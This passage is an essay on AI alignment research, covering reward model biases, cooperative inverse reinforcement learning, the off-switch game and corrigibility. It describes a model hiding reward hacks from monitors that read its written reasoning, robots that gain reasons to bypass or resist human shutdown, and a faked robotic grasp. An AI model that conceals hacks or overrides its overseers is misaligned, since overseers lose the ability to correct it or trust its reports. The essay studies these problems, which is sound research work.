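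In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be used at all. They argue that preferences leave out much of what values contain, and that some values cannot be measured on a single scale. For instance, a rater may choose an answer because it is kind or because it is short, but the comparison records only the choice. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

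One reply is that comparisons can serve such standards too. A developer can ask raters which answer is kinder or better follows a written rule, and developers already do some of this through guidelines for raters. This seems a fair defence of comparisons as a way to collect judgements, but it means that raw preferences are no longer the target, and people still have to agree on the rules.

### What Christian found inside reward models

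In 2021 Christian described how a company such as Twitter could use a learned reward to decide which notifications to send. The company knows something has gone wrong when a user deletes the app, but this happens rarely, so a model could learn which patterns of tapping and scrolling tend to come before a deletion. The company could then optimise for that model, he said, "without necessarily ever really popping the hood". In his later research he examines learned reward models themselves.

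*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines ten reward models that anyone can download, nine from the top 20 of a public leaderboard. The researchers gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-token answer. A token is a unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or an emoji. Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

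Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma put "LOVE" near the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and the obscure word "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama gave high scores to "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model, and to scraps of computer code in the Llama model. Both models also gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals".

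To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering some 7,500 people, things and concepts. The average correlation between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The models agreed more with one another, on about 78% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320th. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st.

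The researchers suspect that this last gap comes from training models to avoid harm. Words for minority groups appear often in the offensive answers that raters reject, so a reward model may learn to give the words themselves low scores. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented. The human ranking is also an imperfect standard, since the website's visitors are volunteers who don't represent the public, and they saw pictures that the models were not given.

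When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the scores were not simply the reverse of those for the best. Some answers scored low on both questions, and a few, including "sonder" and "depends", scored high on both. The models also drew finer distinctions among positive words when the question was positive, and among negative words when it was negative. Raters normally say which answer is better, so reward models may be worse at telling a bad answer from a terrible one, which matters if they are meant to prevent harm.

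Developers usually make a reward model by training a copy of a language model on comparisons. In the 2026 paper, Christian and his colleagues investigated why reward models based on Gemma score "love" highly and those based on Llama score "freedom" highly. They tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative, using psychologists' lists of words about agency (individual goals and success) and communion (relationships with others). On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in a Gemma-based model concerned communion and none concerned agency. In a Llama-based model, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency.

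The same split appears in the language models before anyone trains them on comparisons. The researchers compared how likely Llama and Gemma were to answer with each word, giving little weight to words that neither would use. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But a gap involving Qwen, a third family of models, remained after 100,000 comparisons, and another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team's method deliberately preserves some of the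 base model's abilities, which may explain part of the difference.

So a base model can influence a chatbot both as its starting point and through the reward model that scores it. This complicates Christian's picture of the focus group, because some of what looks like the raters' opinion was already in the base model. The strongest evidence comes from the controlled training runs, in which only the base model differed.

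It is less clear how much the effect matters to someone using a chatbot. A one-word answer has no context, and a word that is offensive on its own may be suitable in a history lesson. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several words and found similar patterns, but did not test them formally. The 2026 paper infers the effect on chatbots from the highest-scoring words, without training chatbots on the different reward models to see how they behave. Both papers study open models, and the large companies' own reward models may differ.

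### "Bullshit" before deception

A reward model learns what people approve of, and people can only judge what they see. OpenAI's 2017 post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved that particular problem.

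Christian used a version of this story in 2021 to explain why he was more worried, for the time being, about "bullshit" than about deliberate deception. A liar knows the truth, has an idea of what you believe and wants you to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter says whatever works. The robot found a movement that its judges rewarded without needing any idea of what they believed. Christian expected "a long slog through that kind of thing" before deception became the main worry, though he thought it eventually would.

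Language models have since provided a less innocent-looking case. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on this written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

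This fits Christian's forecast fairly well. The model may have stopped writing words that lowered its reward, without intending to mislead. But a developer who relies on the written reasoning misses the hack either way, so the distinction between bullshit and deception is less reassuring here than it was with the robot. The slog may also be shorter than Christian expected. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control its written reasoning. A model with this ability need not use it to hide anything, but deliberate concealment would require it.

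Christian hoped that researchers could catch a lying machine in ways that don't work on people. They can ask a model a question, return it to its earlier state, ask a different question and look for contradictions between the answers. This method doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning being honest, but it would miss a model that gave the same false answer every time.

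## Keeping the machine uncertain about its objective

Inverse reinforcement learning and human comparisons both give a machine a reward function that may be wrong, and an ordinary agent cannot represent that possibility. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that if the designer reaches over to stop such an agent, it treats the designer's hand as just another obstacle to getting points.

Russell and his colleagues at CHAI want instead to build machines whose one fixed aim is to do well by a person's own standards. Such a machine starts out unsure what those standards are, and it treats the person's actions, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence about them.

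### A game with a shared reward

A Berkeley team that included Russell turned this plan into a formal game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper starts from two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches people make coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but someone who wants a robot to learn will slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

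In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world. On each turn both see the current state s, choose their actions, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, aH, aR; θ)

Here aH is the human's action, aR is the robot's, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Because both receive the same reward, the robot benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from teaching it.

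One of the team's examples shows why a person benefits from teaching a robot their preferences. The person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Somebody working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, but the robot would then conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that they like both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses the person 0.02 at first but gains them 4.1 from what the robot makes.

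For years, researchers could solve only tiny versions of the game, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a version with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, an assistant helps somebody build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, and both gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose one for each wrong change. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant, not knowing the plan, got most blocks wrong at first and learned to build almost nothing. The team's method trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then uses a search like AlphaGo Zero's to choose what to do.

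Human players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. The new assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player removed a block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

This is good evidence that the game can work beyond toy examples. But each player had one specific house to build, so the assistant always had a definite answer to find. The team compared the method with imitation but not with full RLHF, which is hard to apply here. They also measured how helpful the assistant was, but not whether it would accept being switched off. They suggest training chatbots the same way, with a second language model judging whether the user's task got done. This would reward a chatbot for asking clarifying questions, but the judge could have blind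 spots, as reward models do.

As Laidlaw and colleagues note, Russell argued in 2019 that assistance games could be central to controlling AI far more capable than people. That hope depends mainly on how such a machine responds when people try to switch it off.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

A robot with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would also have a reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

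Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the robot can't tell which. Being off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

- Acting immediately: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is the better choice for the robot because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never the worse choice, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone because doing so serves its own goal. It would have no such reason if it thought the switch went off at random.

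Real people make mistakes. Say the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking a good action costs 7e on average and allowing a bad one costs 6e, so deferring is worth

7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%, so a robot this unsure should defer even to a poor judge.

Now suppose the robot is 99% confident that the action is worth +10, with a 1% chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate. Deferring is better only if e is below about 2%, so the robot has a reason to bypass anyone who errs more often than that. This calculation simplifies by using a single error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring when an action could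 be disastrous.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. It would leave its off switch working but be of little use, because it could no longer identify which actions were worth proposing. In the team's simulations, the loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Christian's tightrope

Christian gives the example of a driver who, reaching for a drink, accidentally elbows the button that turns off the autopilot. The driver isn't holding the steering wheel, so the car should probably keep driving. In the calculation above, the car is nearly certain that staying in control is right, and the bump is a very unreliable sign that it should stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a toddler riding alone to preschool, who should not have a big red off switch within reach.

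These cases reverse the usual horror story, in which HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship. Christian called the problem a "tightrope act". A car that obeys every press of the button will sometimes respond to an accidental bump from an elbow, but if it second-guesses the driver, it will sometimes ignore a person who has seen something it missed. Wiblin recalled that Christian had at first been very excited by uncertain objectives, then realised that they could fail catastrophically in both directions. Christian agreed and said researchers needed much better models of human irrationality from cognitive science.

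Christian returned to the problem in his *Daedalus* essay, where he discusses HAL alongside a Ray Bradbury story about an automated nursery that gives two children whatever they imagine, including lions that eat people. He considers several reasons a machine might refuse a request. It could give weight to other people's wishes, as chatbots do when they decline to help with a bomb. It could also consider what the person will later be glad of, which of their conflicting goals is the higher one, or what is good for them whether they want it or not. All of these might help a compulsive gambler, but they would also give a machine reasons to ignore someone who tries to switch it off.

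### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's probabilities are sensible. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better than one that always obeys. But it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

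This is fine for a robot with a good model. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey its first few orders and check whether its model can account for them. If it can't, the robot should keep obeying. They want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

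*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a robot ignore human instructions. The robot in its example chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one case in ten, a wrong sign in the robot's code turns the possible loss of 50 into an expected gain of 54. The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever anybody tells it. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which is more than it can earn in any game. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the robot still wrongly calculates that it should carry on.

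If the programmers instead force the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action first and then a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points. But the robot may find a way to avoid situations where the switch works. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thought this could well be compatible with CIRL, so his argument is more a reason not to rely on Russell's approach alone than a refutation of it.

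In *Corrigibility*, MIRI researchers Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already raised a deeper objection, that a machine can be unsure what is good and still follow a faulty method for finding out. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will study the question, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. A corrigible AI system, as the paper defines it, lets people alter it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, keeps its safety measures working, and builds new systems only if they are corrigible too.

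Defenders of CIRL can reply that their robot serves whatever the person values, so an attempt to switch it off counts as evidence against the drugs. This answers the example but not the whole objection, because somebody still has to program the rule that connects people's behaviour to their values, and behaviour alone can't show which rule is right. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept corrections to its estimate of what people want, but not to the rule it uses to make that estimate.

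Soares and colleagues had no solution. They considered rewarding an agent for shutting down when somebody presses a shutdown button. If the reward is too small, the agent has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming. An exact balance makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered that uncertainty about the objective works better, since it gives the robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. They acknowledged, though, that a robot that can learn about people's wishes in other ways might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

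Anthropic takes a less mathematical approach to its Claude models. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), a document it uses in training, the company asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict. By safety it means not undermining appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development, and it gives as its reason that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is close to the advice of Milli and colleagues. It also responds to the MIRI objection more directly than CIRL does, because Claude is supposed to respect oversight without first calculating that doing so is worthwhile. But no theorem shows that training on such a document works, and in some tests language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

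### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Russell's idea also applies when somebody does write down a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward function works well on test maps with dirt and grass, but it contains no penalty for lava because she never thought of it. When the robot later encounters lava, it will drive straight in if it takes the function literally.

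Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as a clue to what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward function that produced good behaviour on her test maps:

P(stated reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the test maps)

β is higher for a more skilful designer. The robot uses this formula to work backwards from the stated reward to the possible true ones. Since the test maps had no lava, a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as one with none. The robot therefore can't rule out the penalty.

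The machine also has to plan cautiously. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10. The average is 0, so a robot that plans by averages will take a short cut across it. A robot that plans for the worst counts the lava as −10 and goes round. Planning for the worst needs a reference point, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions comparing each state with a baseline. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, a very unsure robot will tend to stay there.

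In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It was also tested on a version of Amodei's boat race in which two signals agree during testing but differ later, and it handled this by going only to targets indicated by both signals. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that future robots would ask the designer instead. Christian likes the idea for the same reason, and said he would not be surprised if future systems went back to check what people meant when a case was unclear.

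Another way to make a machine cautious is to penalise it for changing the world more than its task requires. Such an impact penalty is hard to define. Christian repeats a joke about an AI system that cures a patient's cancer and then kills the patient, so that the world ends up as it would have been without the cure. Stuart Armstrong suggested listing millions of measurable facts and penalising any change nobody asked for. DeepMind researchers tested penalties for irreversible steps in a simulated warehouse where an agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Alex Turner's method picks a few goals at random and checks whether the agent could still achieve them after each action. It worked surprisingly well at protecting things people care about, such as vases and cats, but only in small simulated worlds. Christian thought it far from obvious how to extend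 such methods to the real world.

### Uncertainty about facts

Alice's robot did worse when its only information about the ground came from a program that sorted everything into dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target. An image classifier may report a 90% chance that a picture shows a hot dog without indicating that the picture is unlike any in its training data.

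*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives a simple way to measure this second kind of doubt. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. Gal and Ghahramani left dropout on after training and compared the network's answers. If the answer is roughly the same whichever 10% of the network is off, it is fairly stable, but if the estimate jumps between 20% and 95%, the original 90% deserves little trust. They showed that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical way to update beliefs on evidence, which usually takes too much computation for large networks.

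Christian connects this work with the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The woman was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it predicted her path again from scratch. Christian, who had read the official accident report, said most drivers would take their own changing guesses as a reason to brake. Uber had also cut the safety staff in each car from two to one, the remaining person was apparently distracted, and the company had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking.

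The changing labels already showed that the software was uncertain, though dropout might have measured that uncertainty more precisely. But the car had no rule for braking when the software was uncertain. Such a rule has a drawback, as Wiblin pointed out, because a car that is too cautious about obstacles will keep stopping and starting.

Language models also have to handle uncertainty about their answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance when it can't answer a question correctly. In its October and November 2026 tests, leading models differed widely, which suggests that a capable model can learn not to guess.

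Christian worries more about possibilities a model leaves out. As far as he understood, Uber's training data showed pedestrians only at crossings, so the software had not been trained to handle someone crossing elsewhere. He finds it haunting that a model could be "powerful enough to essentially enforce the limits of its own understanding". Cars whose model omits jaywalking would kill jaywalkers, people would stop jaywalking, and the model would become accurate. In the last pages of the book, he extends this worry to simplified models of the world in general, including economic ones.

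One crash doesn't show that the whole process will happen, and in this case people noticed the failure and investigated it. The worry is more serious for a machine that can resist correction. If its model omits something people care about, it may treat their objections as mistakes, like the robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations.
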